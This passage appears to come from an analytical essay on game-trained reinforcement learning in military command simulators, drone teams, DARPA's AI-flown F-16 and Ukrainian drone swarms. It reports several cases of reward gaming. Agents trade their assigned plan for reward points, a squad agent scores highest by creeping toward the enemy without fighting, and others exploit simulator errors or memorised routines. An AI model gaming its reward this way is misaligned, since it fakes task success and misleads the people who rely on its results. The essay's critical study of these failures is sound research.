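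Choosing w is also the smallest part of the work. The simulator needs to model civilians who live somewhere, take shelter or flee, and calculate what a shell does to the people in a building. The agent has to be able to detect civilians. OpSim gave it 17 pieces of information about each unit, including its position, ammunition and the enemies it could perceive, but nothing about bystanders. The agent would also need to receive some mistaken reports, because it gets no practice in handling doubt if every "civilian" label is correct.

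Including surrender would require further changes. The agent's twelve possible actions were ways of moving, stopping and firing, or doing nothing, so a unit could not give up and the other side could not take prisoners. The designers would also have to decide when soldiers stop fighting, how they signal it, and how often the signal is a trick.

Even then, a points penalty may be the wrong tool. An agent that loses 5 points for firing on surrendering soldiers will still fire whenever it expects to gain 6 by doing so, but the law forbids the attack whatever the commander stands to gain. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) make a related point in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force. They say that law, ethics or decency must sometimes rule out a choice altogether.

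These omissions are understandable in a first experiment about two armies in a desert, but they limit what we can conclude from its casualty figures. Losing a tenth as many friendly units would be a major benefit if it held up in reality. That alone would not settle whether autonomy is justified, and the experiment offers no evidence on how much achieving this would harm people outside the two armies.

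### ReLeGs and the officer with basic tactics

The German project followed AlphaStar more closely. Doll and colleagues presented it at a NATO symposium in 2021 in *From the Game Map to the Battlefield*, which describes using DeepMind's AlphaStar techniques to support military decision-makers. Their agent commanded a battalion in a simulator called ReLeGSim and chose among about 58,000 possible actions at each step, a number far smaller than AlphaStar's but comparable to OpenAI Five's.

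*Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same programme, explains how the agent works. One part of the network processes the terrain as an image, another processes tables of the units on both sides, and a third takes in general facts about the battle. A memory component combines their outputs over time. The agent then builds its order in stages, as AlphaStar did. It picks a company, then an action such as moving, observing or requesting artillery fire, and finally a destination or target. The choices at each stage depend on the earlier ones, so the agent can't request artillery fire when there is nothing in range.

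The German team first tried to train the agent to imitate recorded play, as in AlphaStar's first stage, but this failed. Reinforcement learning then produced an agent that could fight, but it made some odd flanking moves, and an officer beat it with basic tactics. One officer's victory is only an anecdote, like the ten human games in TigerClaw, but it is still an awkward result because a real enemy would try basic tactics first.

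Doll and colleagues write that people should make the decisions and machines should support them. They also write that AlphaStar beat humans in 98.8% of games, which is wrong. The published result was that AlphaStar's rating placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. A player can hold that rank while losing many games, because the server tries to match opponents of similar strength. An officer deciding how much to rely on such a system could mistake a 98.8% win rate for its chance of winning the next battle.

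### Penalties failed and prohibitions worked

After 2021 the Germans gave their agent a different task, testing a commander's plans. The commander would draw attack arrows and objectives on a map, and the agents would carry out the plan repeatedly against an opposing force. Maps of where the units moved and fought would show where the plan tended to fail. The commander could compare several plans by how often they succeeded, how many troops they lost and how long they took. Möbius and colleagues mention reducing collateral damage among the aims planners must balance, but these measures do not include it.

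In its new job of testing plans, the agent had to follow the plan it was given, and the team first tried to ensure this through the reward function. The agent gained a few points for staying near its assigned route and lost a few for straying. More complicated plans needed more such terms, which began to conflict with one another. The term for avoiding losses, for example, discouraged the agent from pursuing the enemy. The reward code grew to more than 200 lines, and the team had trouble understanding it. In 2023, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues had found in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* that agents with penalties of this kind often sacrificed the plan to collect reward.

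The solution was to remove the forbidden actions from the agent's list of options, a method called action masking. Suppose an agent has a 60% probability of taking a shortcut, 30% of following its assigned road and 10% of halting. Training with a penalty lowers the probability of the shortcut but may not bring it to zero. A mask removes the shortcut and raises the other two probabilities in proportion, to 75% for the road and 25% for halting. The reward function could then be limited to the main goals of the mission again.

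Masking is a better model for a ban on attacking civilians than the penalty w, because no military advantage can outweigh it. But the mask works in ReLeGSim because the simulator has the exact location of the road. To apply a mask against firing on people who have surrendered, a person or sensor must first identify them. Möbius and colleagues also point out that strict masks can stop an agent from leaving its route to avoid a threat or use an opportunity. An officer would sometimes want to allow that, so deciding what to prohibit is still a command decision.

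In *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), Möbius, Fischer and colleagues returned to imitation in a different form. They proposed that the agent learn doctrine from demonstrations by simple programs that follow established tactics. These demonstrations alternate with the agent's own trial and error. This gets around the shortage of recorded battles, since the programs can produce as many demonstrations as needed. The method helped most early in training.

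The scale is still modest. In the 2025 experiments, training began with one attacker and no defenders and progressed through 14 levels to seven units on each side. Training took 12 days on one high-end graphics card and 60 processors. The team had also tried a chain of command in which a higher-level agent set goals for those below it. The lower-level agents had difficulty following orders while responding to their own tactical situation, and the team abandoned the design. Black and Darken (2024), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, were pursuing such a hierarchy in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* because they judged that reinforcement learning had yet to match people in the long, complicated tasks typical of combat simulations.

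### RAND's ten games and ten command tasks

Walsh and colleagues at RAND doubted that success at games says much about command in the first place. They chose ten games and test problems that AI researchers use, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II, and ten command tasks, including planning a day of air attacks, finding isolated personnel and retargeting nuclear weapons. They then rated each on ten features that make a problem hard, from 0 for absent to 4 for present to a large extent. Their ratings for chess and for managing the radar on an AWACS surveillance aircraft show the method:

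| What makes the problem hard | Chess | AWACS radar |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions must come quickly | 3 | 3 |
| The environment changes | 0 | 3 |
| There are many possible situations | 2 | 2 |
| The problem does not split into parts | 3 | 2 |
| Data for training are scarce | 0 | 2 |
| Signals are noisy | 0 | 3 |
| Actions have uncertain results | 0 | 1 |
| Goals are unclear | 0 | 1 |
| Information is missing | 0 | 2 |
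| Lives or other things of value are at stake | 0 | 3 |

Chess scores at least as high on the features that people associate with difficult games. The radar operator also has to deal with bad weather, jamming, rules of engagement that may change, and the danger of losing aircraft and people. Walsh and colleagues conclude that game-playing systems reach superhuman performance by exploiting regularities, which nature and the enemy disrupt in war. They recommend building systems that combine several methods and testing them on problems closer to military work.

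The ratings are less reliable than they look. Two members of the team scored each game, but only one officer scored each command task, so nobody knows whether a second officer would have agreed. Chess also makes it easy to show a gap between games and command. StarCraft, which hides the enemy, would look less remote from the radar operator's job. Walsh and colleagues were not opposed to using games for research. In one case study, they used a StarCraft II map to train a simulated surveillance platform with the same learning algorithm that the Army used in TigerClaw.

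Goecks and colleagues cite the RAND comparison and respond by improving the environment, not by answering it point by point. They moved from StarCraft to OpSim, and they recommend varying the terrain, forces and positions during training so that the agent can't rely on one fixed battle. They also consider an agent that exploits errors useful, as theirs did with the impassable terrain, because it exposes faults that the laboratory can fix.

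This is a reasonable research plan, but it addresses the complaint about unrealistic rules better than the one about a changing world. The laboratory trained and tested its agents on the same TigerClaw attack, and Goecks and colleagues say it is still an open question how much variety an agent needs. Agents of this kind proved fragile when researchers corrupted the information reaching them. People can also repair only the simulator errors they notice, and Goecks and colleagues warn that people often discover such tricks only when they closely examine the finished agent's behaviour.

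### From artificial commander to planning assistant

*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) instead uses a language model to draft "courses of action", the Army's term for the alternative plans a staff prepares for its commander. The model reads extracts from military doctrine and a description of the mission in text and images. It produces a first plan within seconds, and the commander can ask for changes before approving it. The test again used a militarised version of StarCraft II and compared COA-GPT with an expert human and reinforcement-learning agents.

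COA-GPT needs no practice battles for each new mission, because the model combines general knowledge from its training with the mission details in the text it is given. This avoids the slow retraining that makes a TigerClaw agent hard to use in a changing war. It also removes a safeguard of reinforcement learning, which tries out a policy in at least some simulated battles during training. A language model can write a persuasive plan that no one has tried, so a simulation or an experienced officer must then test it.

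Other programmes have taken a similar approach. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project applies language models to planning for whole theatres of war. Breaking Defense reports that staff officers at an Air Force wargame in Las Vegas tried tools that programmers had built in two weeks. The Air Force says the officers made decisions seven times as fast. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the decisions, and making poor decisions faster would leave a staff worse off.

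In Germany, a study called KITCH is exploring how to connect a language model to a military simulation. The German group had already tried using language in 2022, when Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues had an agent write its orders to units in ordinary sentences. There were far too many possible sentences, and many of those the agent produced were not valid orders, so the group went back to a fixed menu of actions. Newer models write much better, but the experience suggests using language to discuss a plan and a menu with masks to carry it out.

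The US Army is still pursuing reinforcement learning. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point for leaders of small units, who may have only a few hours to plan. A leader marks a route and an enemy position in the mapping software soldiers already use, and a simulator plays out the mission. This worked for a single squad. In a second mode, a reinforcement-learning agent was supposed to find a better plan within six hours on a $4,000 to $5,000 desktop computer.

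In the second mode, a squad of about ten had to destroy a similar enemy squad in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. The agent received only its own position and that of its objective. Corbett tested five versions of the training, and none produced a successful plan. In three of them the squad killed no one and lost no one, yet these three earned the highest average rewards, between about 7.8 and 8.7 points.

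Corbett thinks that the agents settled too early on a mediocre plan. The reward scheme may also explain why they did poorly. Killing all ten enemies without losses would earn 5 points for the victory and 0.45 for each kill, or 9.5 in total, and would end the exercise. To guide the squad toward the fight, the designer had also added a reward of 0.002 points per decision for moving closer to the enemy. An exercise could last 5,000 steps, so an agent that made one decision per step could collect up to 10 points by approaching slowly and never fighting. The penalty for moving away was only 0.0008 points, so even walking back and forth earned points overall.

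Corbett's next idea is to start from the leader's own plan. The method, called advantage-weighted actor-critic, learns from example actions but gives more weight to those that turn out well. If A is the estimated advantage of an action over the policy's usual behaviour, its weight is

exp(A/λ)

where λ sets how strongly the method favours good actions. With λ = 1, an action that is one point better than usual gets a weight of about 2.7, and one that is a point worse gets about 0.37. The agent therefore copies the leader's plan mainly where it works and looks for improvements elsewhere. Corbett has not yet tested it. The approach resembles AlphaStar's use of human games, but with one plan by a tired lieutenant in place of a huge archive.

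AGAMOTTO's reward table has entries for enemy deaths, friendly deaths, distance and collisions with obstacles. It still has no entry for civilians, five years after TigerClaw and with the battle now set in a village. The simulated soldiers also can't enter the buildings or take cover in them. A leader could reasonably use the simulator to estimate how long a march will take, but its casualty estimates for a fight among houses deserve much less trust.

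The two armies started from different places but have arrived at similar approaches. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) sets out the Army Research Laboratory's later agenda, in which people correct the machine's plans, give it demonstrations and impose constraints that prohibit undesirable actions. This is close to the German combination of doctrine and masks. The American ambition goes further, as Narayanan and colleagues imagine that by 2035 most of the force will be robots, and that the command system will both advise human commanders and produce detailed orders for the machines. A commander may need only a single click to turn the system's recommendation into an order to a robot.

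In Germany, Möbius and colleagues plan to extend their system to drone swarm missions in a project called KITU. According to Defense News' *German military's metaverse promises virtual foes with an AI punch* (2023), researchers on GhostPlay, a German combat simulation whose virtual enemies improve through repeated battles, had begun to consider moving some of its decision-making into existing military equipment.

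## From simulated skirmishes to real aircraft and drones

The artificial commanders in TigerClaw and ReLeGs directed a whole force from one place. Drones may lose radio contact with a central commander, so researchers have also trained teams whose members choose their own actions, first in small StarCraft battles and later with real drones. Over the same years, DARPA moved trained AI pilots from simulated dogfights to a real F-16.

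### One agent for each unit

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC), by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), removed StarCraft II's economy and kept only unit control. AlphaStar moved its whole army with one network, but in SMAC a separate agent controls each unit. An agent can see only within nine units of map distance and shoot only at enemies within six, so it usually has to move before it can fire. Agents can't send messages, and when a teammate disappears from view, an agent can't tell whether that teammate is dead or just far away.

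The challenge has 14 scenarios against the game's scripted opponent. In one, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, must keep backing away from five Zealots, which fight hand to hand. In another, six Zealots must block a narrow corridor so that 24 Zerglings can't surround them. In most fights, the agents must also concentrate fire on one enemy without wasting shots on a target that is about to die, a mistake JEV-Star's units tended to make. The default reward is based on damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning. Losing a unit carries no penalty, so the agents learn to protect one another only where that helps them win.

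The agents learn with information about the whole battle and then fight using only their own observations, as in most of the game systems that Li and colleagues reviewed. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. In SMAC, the learning program can use the position and health of every unit on the map, and everything each agent has seen and done. OpenAI Five's copies shared almost all their data, so they never had to fight with such a limited view.

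### When the best move depends on a teammate

To learn from a team's result, the program has to work out how much each unit's action was worth. QMIX, the method that Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a separate set of estimates for each unit, like those for the damaged tank that could fight or withdraw. A second network, the mixing network, combines the units' values into one value for the team. If Qₐ is unit a's value for its action and Q_tot is the team's value, QMIX requires

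∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every unit a

The team's value never falls when one unit's own value rises. Five units with ten actions each have 100,000 possible combinations, but this rule removes the need to search them all. Each unit can pick the best of its own ten actions without messaging the others, and the result is also the team's best combination. Engineers enforce the rule by keeping the mixing network's weights from going negative. Those weights depend on the full state of the battle, which is available only during training, and engineers can discard the mixing network afterward.

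The rule allows a good deal of teamwork. Suppose a team earns 0 if neither of two units attacks, 1 if one does and 8 if both do. A sum of the units' values can't represent this, because if each attack adds 1, two attacks add 2 rather than 8. QMIX can represent it, since the team earns more when a unit attacks, whatever the other unit does.

Now suppose that the enemy destroys anyone who attacks alone:

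| | Unit 2 attacks | Unit 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 attacks | 8 | −12 |
| Unit 1 holds | −12 | 0 |

Unit 1 should attack if unit 2 attacks and hold if unit 2 holds. QMIX has to rank one of these actions above the other for unit 1 without information about what unit 2 is about to do, so neither ranking can reproduce the table.

Which ranking it settles on depends on practice. Say each unit attacks at random one time in ten during training. Both attack in 1% of trials, exactly one attacks in 18%, and neither does in 81%. QMIX looks for the team values that fit these results with the smallest squared error. The best fit ranks holding first, because that gets the 81% exactly right. A joint attack then can't have a higher value than a lone attack, and the closest fit gives both the same average:

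(0.01 × 8 − 0.18 × 12) / 0.19 ≈ −11

So QMIX estimates the value of a joint attack at −11, when the true value is 8. Both units therefore hold, and the team earns nothing. If the units had attacked half the time in training, the best fit would have ranked attacking first.

The payoffs come from Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), who analysed this weakness in *Weighted QMIX*. Their remedy counts an error in full where the current estimate is too low and only fractionally elsewhere, so a rare but valuable joint action can outweigh many mediocre ones. They tested it on eight simulated predators that lost 2 points whenever one of them tried to catch prey alone. QMIX never learned to earn a positive score, but the weighted versions solved the task. In the corridor scenario, however, the weighted versions did worse than QMIX until the researchers changed the design of one of the networks.

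Units can also coordinate without sending messages by working out what they both see. Two drones can do this if they see each other and each knows how far the other can see. In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) had pairs of StarCraft units choose joint actions from this common knowledge. Both units ran the same calculation with the same random numbers, so they arrived at the same plan. The method outperformed QMIX. However, a unit that sees the pair but is outside their view is left out of the plan, and noisy sensors can make the pair disagree about what they both see. In a simple test game, performance declined gradually as the noise increased.

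### Winning without looking

By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle in most SMAC scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this success depended on seeing the battlefield. They trained agents that received only their own identity number and the number of steps since the battle began, with no information about the enemy or their own side. In several scenarios, these agents won as often as agents that could see the battlefield, and in some harder ones they still won a large share of battles. They failed to learn a good policy in only four scenarios.

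They could do this because every battle in a scenario started with the same units in much the same places, against a scripted opponent. An agent could win by repeating a fixed routine, such as walking left for ten steps and then shooting at enemy number three. Near-perfect scores on SMAC were therefore weak evidence that the agents could respond to a changing fight.

SMACv2, the revised benchmark, randomizes the mix of units and their starting positions before each battle. The blind agents could not learn a good policy in any of its scenarios. Ordinary agents won roughly half their battles when the two sides were equal in number, but very few when 20 units faced 23.

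Ellis and colleagues also made a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can be sure of seeing it afterwards. Its teammates have to infer where the enemy is from what that agent does. QMIX and another leading method struggled to reach even modest win rates. Both methods came close to solving some of the same battles when every agent could see every enemy in range, but giving the teammates a 50% chance of seeing each enemy barely helped.

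An army could run the same blindfold test on its own simulators. TigerClaw's agents trained and fought in one fixed attack, so their low losses don't show how much they were reacting to the enemy. In a review from the US Army Research Laboratory, Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022) conclude that reinforcement learning algorithms don't generalise to goals, capabilities or teammates absent from their training. They warn that an agent which merely acts optimally could cause catastrophic losses if the mission changes unexpectedly. They still consider reinforcement learning the most promising route to coordinated military robots.

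### What changes when the drone is real

A StarCraft unit always receives its order and always moves at the speed in the rulebook. Real drones differ from their simulations in several ways, which together produce the sim-to-real gap:

- **Physics.** Air swirls around the rotors, batteries weaken, and cables go slack and snap tight. In *ASTER* (2026), a drone with a hanging load completed a loop in 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 seconds in reality, or 37% longer. Over two loops the difference shrank to 9%.
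- **Sensing.** *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that learned to right itself and hover. The real drone drifted further than the simulated one, mainly because the sensor that tracks movement over the ground became unreliable in some conditions.
- **Delay.** A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers half a metre in a tenth of a second. If a command takes that long to act, the drone is already somewhere else.
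- **Lost messages.** Suppose a neighbour reports its position ten times a second and the radio drops three reports in a row. At the same speed, the neighbour could be 2 metres from its last known position when the next report arrives.

Because of these differences, drones that never crash in simulation can crash on a real track. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), this happened with two training methods. Drones that had learned by racing an opponent crashed less often than those trained by the other method, and their real speed was closer to their simulated speed. This favours the competitive training used in the games. Results against unfamiliar opponents were still hard to predict, because a drone's performance depends partly on what its opponent does.

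The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings between practice flights. If engineers don't know exactly how a cable will behave, they change its simulated behaviour for every flight, and the policy has to work across the whole range. OpenAI did something similar when it gave the monster Roshan a random amount of health. Domain randomisation covers only the differences that engineers think to vary, and a policy that must cope with many possible drones may fly less sharply than one tuned to a single drone. *E2E-Fly* (2026) combined it with careful measurement of the real drone, compensation for delays and simulated sensor noise. Together these brought real and simulated flights close enough for the policies to work on the real drone without further tuning.

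### Learned teams in the air

Choi, So and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones at MIT to carry a load hanging from cables to a given place and turn it to a given angle. Each drone runs the same policy and acts on what it can observe nearby. Most earlier physical demonstrations of this task used two or three drones. The MIT team flew up to six, although it had trained the policy only with teams of three, four and five. In some flights, other drone teams served as moving obstacles.

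The simulator was crude. It represented the scene in two dimensions, seen from above, and replaced the cables with imaginary springs. The springs had an estimated stiffness of about 0.18 newtons per metre, which training varied between 0.05 and 0.30. Training also added errors of up to 5% to positions and up to 30% to velocities. It took about 12 hours on one workstation.

To prevent collisions, the MIT drones also learned a function that estimates the worst future breach of a safety limit under their current policy. Training then filters out policy changes that this function predicts will be unsafe. A real drone never follows its commands exactly, so the limits need a margin. If a drone can stray up to 3 centimetres from its commanded position, for example, it must plan to keep an extra 3 centimetres from a wall. The team proved that such a margin also keeps the drone safe between decisions,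 provided that the policy respects the stricter limits and the engineers know the largest possible error. The guarantee no longer holds if a gust pushes the drone further than that.

A South Korean group avoided the problem of lost messages by using drones that did not communicate with each other. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) flew five drones through indoor and outdoor courses with obstacles. South Korea's defence procurement agency partly funded the work. The lead drone had a list of waypoints and used a conventional planner. The four followers did not know the destination or which drone was leading. Each used a laser scanner to find its neighbours and had learned to stay near them without hitting anything, so the group moved along with the leader. An operator would therefore need to give a new destination to only one drone.

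Flocking programs usually make each drone match its neighbours' average direction. The Korean team left this rule out because it would have diluted the leader's influence when the leader turned, so the followers only stayed close and avoided crowding each other. The team also withheld each follower's own map position from the policy, although the drone could calculate it. With that information, a follower might have learned what to do at particular places on the training map, much as SMAC agents could learn what to do at particular moments.

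Drones that act independently in the air can still depend on laboratory equipment. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two small drones carried a load using policies that ran on board 250 times a second and exchanged no messages. But a motion-capture system in the room supplied the positions of the load and the other drone. In the project's wind tests, the average error in holding position rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 centimetres.

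Researchers have also flown teams of similar size with conventional control. The Korean group's survey of earlier work includes four drones that crossed natural forests and six that flew together indoors, none of which needed to communicate or learn by reinforcement. Where drones can share their planned routes, hand-designed planners have guided them through dense woodland. Advocates of learning argue that fixed rules can trap a drone between conflicting aims, such as staying with the group and avoiding a tree, and that nobody can write good rules for every setting. This is plausible, but the number of drones flown is not evidence for it. To compare the methods, researchers would have to fly both over the same course many times and count the failures. A military buyer would also want those counts for flights in bad weather and under deliberate interference.

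### The dogfight DARPA could stage only in a simulator

DARPA's experiments with fighter aircraft began with one-on-one contests, which avoid the problem of teamwork. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, agents from eight companies flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winner, from the small Maryland company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0. The score is sometimes given as 15–0, but DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event, both report 5–0.

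HotHardware's *DARPA's AlphaDogfight Aerial Competition Results In Flawless AI Victory* reports that Heron listed StarCraft II among its earlier AI projects. According to *AI Versus Ace*, Heron's agent trained by reinforcement learning over four billion simulated dogfights.

The conditions favoured the machine. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), the pilot flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. The agent flew very aggressively, and an official told Breaking Defense that it had shown "superhuman aiming ability". He added that the result was not definitive and applied to one specific scenario. Most importantly, the agents had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). In a simulation, an agent can risk a collision for a better shot and start again, so those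 five victories don't show how it would have done under the rules of a real training flight.

### Learned pilots in a real F-16

In December 2022, software from four teams flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports several flights against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulation. DARPA skipped a planned stage of testing the software on smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

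The AI then faced a human pilot in another real F-16. *Flying* magazine dates the first such dogfight to September 2023, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) says that the flights continued the following year. The Debrief explains that the software now had to obey flight safety rules, including those for avoiding the ground and other aircraft. It never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense. The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, but Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

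DARPA's announcement gives no score for these fights. Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of what the tests accomplished, because they were meant to find out whether people could trust a learning system to fly a fighter. That purpose is reasonable, and an aircraft keeping to the rules near another jet is harder to dismiss than a win in a simulator. But without a score, nobody can cite the flights as proof that the machine outfights human pilots. The flights also tested manoeuvring and did not test the decision to kill someone.

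An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that engineers could use flight data from the X-62A to update an agent and fly it again within hours. This partly answers the worry that a learned policy will be out of date by the time anyone retrains it, at least where the engineers have the aircraft and its data.

Air combat between teams of AI pilots is at an earlier stage. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues borrowed league-based self-play and centralised training for *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Swiss project with the country's defence procurement office. Their system has separate policies for fighting and escaping, and an artificial commander chooses which one each aircraft uses. The researchers report that this division helped, whereas the German team had abandoned its chain of command. But the simulated aircraft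 all fly at the same altitude, and both sides have perfect information.

### The method made the journey

The flights are good evidence that the training method used for games can also work for real machines. OpenAI trained its Dota system with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. The Korean followers learned with the same algorithm, and the MIT drones with a variant that adds safety constraints. Each team had to simulate its own task, write a reward function for it and train a new network.

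No network trained to play StarCraft or Dota flew any of these aircraft. Several of the drone policies went from simulation to real drones without further training, but they were trained in simulations of their own task, not in a commercial game.

DARPA's programme aimed to make the pilot a "battle manager" who supervises several aircraft while AI handles the close fighting, but the dogfights did not test this. To learn whether pilots would let go of the controls, DARPA's researchers used sensors to measure the physical reactions of people in the cockpits of L-29 training jets as the AI flew. A pilot who keeps checking on one aircraft will have little attention left for the others.

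## Drone swarms in Ukraine and in military programmes

Ukrainian drone crews face the same problem of divided attention in combat, where the enemy also jams their radios and shoots at their aircraft. Some crews now use software that lets a few people direct a group of drones. In some of these systems people choose each target, while in others they may choose only the area to search. News reports often use "swarm" for all of these systems and for large attacks in which the drones don't coordinate.

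Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site, uses "swarm" only for drones that share information and redistribute their tasks after losses. A hundred drones launched together along pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, even if planners time the routes so well that the attack looks coordinated from the ground. By this standard, Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones are salvos, because the drones generally follow assigned routes and there is no public evidence that they reassign targets among themselves. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb was not a swarm either. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked bases for strategic aircraft with 117 small drones already positioned deep inside Russia, and the operation succeeded because of 18 months of human preparation.

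Serhii Kupriienko heads Swarmer, which makes Ukraine's best-documented swarm software. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, he defines a swarm more strictly, as a group in which every drone has full information about all the others and can make decisions without a leader, so that no single loss disables the group. OpenAI Five's copies shared their data in much this way, but the standard is hard for drones to meet because their messages may not get through.

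### Three drones over a trench

In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reported the first known routine use of drone swarms in combat. According to an extract on Slashdot, Ukrainian forces first used software from the company Swarmer to lay mines, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. An officer said his drone unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used it with as many as eight, and Swarmer had tested it with 25. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the same report, adds that the company designed the software for up to 690 drones and was preparing a test with 100.

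In a common attack on a trench, one drone scouts and two others carry up to 25 small bombs each. The operator gives the drones a zone to search. The scout drone maps a route for the bombers, and the software determines which bomber attacks and when, based on each bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery and remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until the software detects that the target is destroyed.

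It is less clear who decides on the attack itself. In the Journal's account, the operator gives the drones a zone and "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator waits until an enemy position appears and then orders the attack, or that the operator gives the order in advance and the drones carry it out when they find something. *Drone Swarms Go to War* supports the first reading, because it describes an operator who orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. In that case, a person has looked at the trench before any bombs fall. On the second reading, the recognition software determines whether there is a trench, and the weapon would probably count as autonomous under the US directive.

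The operator can also abort a mission that is going wrong, but not quickly enough to stop a particular bomb. The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit meant to make jamming harder. An operator who sees a soldier raise a white flag just after a transmission would have to wait nearly a minute to call off the bombers, and the average wait would be half a minute.

### What a hundred thousand missions count

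Swarmer's mission figures are much larger than the officer's. In September 2025, Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that the total was more than 70,000 operations. A month later, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) reported over 82,000 combat missions. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Swarmer (2026) claimed more than 100,000 since April 2024.

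These are missions that the software supported in some way, and they can't all have been swarm attacks on the scale the officer described. Reaching 70,000 would take 700 units carrying out a hundred swarm attacks each. Most of the missions were probably simpler, perhaps with one drone at a time. The figures come from a company that is trying to sell software and shares, and they don't include how often the attacks succeeded or how many drones Ukraine lost. They are good evidence that Ukrainian crews find the software useful, but not that swarms fight better than the same number of separately piloted drones.

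The savings in labour are still modest. Defense One reports that the software reduced the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. A mission usually uses three drones, so this is still one crew member per drone, not counting the people who prepare the aircraft. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that the numbers in practice were lower. He attributed this more to physical preparation than to the software, because each drone requires a team. Units in StarCraft need no such preparation before they can fight.

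### A simple rule could coordinate the bombers

None of these accounts establishes that Swarmer's drones learned to coordinate by reinforcement learning, or that the software is connected with game-playing agents. *Drone Swarms Go to War* mentions an "AI engine" that manages the swarm, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that data from combat missions informs the company's machine-learning models, but neither identifies a training method. According to The Air Current, Swarmer concentrates on coordination and uses outside suppliers for jam-resistant communications, navigation without satellites and guidance in the last part of an attack. It also adapts its AI to each type of drone, which takes a few weeks to a few months.

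The behaviour could come from a simple rule written by a programmer. Suppose the rule is to send the nearest bomber that has a bomb left and enough battery to attack and fly home. Bomber A is 300 metres from the trench with four minutes of battery, and bomber B is 500 metres away with twelve. If the attack and the flight home take six minutes, the rule sends B. If Russian soldiers shoot B down, the drones apply the rule again to the remaining bombers. An observer would see the drones divide up the work and adapt to losses, although none of them had learned to do so.

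Each drone can run the rule for itself. If they all have the same information, they reach the same answer without a leader, as the pairs of StarCraft units did when they planned from common knowledge. But if jamming blocks A's latest battery report, A may calculate that B should attack while B, using an older report in which A has ten minutes left, calculates that A should. Neither then attacks. A learned policy would face the same problem and might handle it better if its training included lost messages, but a programmer could also add a rule for them, such as sending a second bomber if no explosion follows within 20 seconds.

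We can learn little from the reported attacks about whether training methods from games are in use at the Ukrainian front. A better test would be to jam the same group of drones while it runs learned software and again while it runs programmed software, then compare the number of failed attacks.

### One operator with a map

The Ukrainian system that looks most like a strategy game carries supplies. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator selects an area on a map, and the software calculates routes for the whole group and prevents collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator sees them all in one interface, switches between them with a click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

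The ministry reports that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the system. It doesn't give the number of flights or say whether the battalion also received more drones or crews that month, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the software. But the claim is plausible, because long flights to a known destination are easy to automate and the operator's skill matters mostly at the end of the flight.

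Here one person directs many units, much as a StarCraft player does. The designers didn't necessarily borrow the idea from games. Anyone who has to direct a dozen aircraft might put them on a map and make them selectable, and automatic route planning doesn't require reinforcement learning.

### Five drones and a tank

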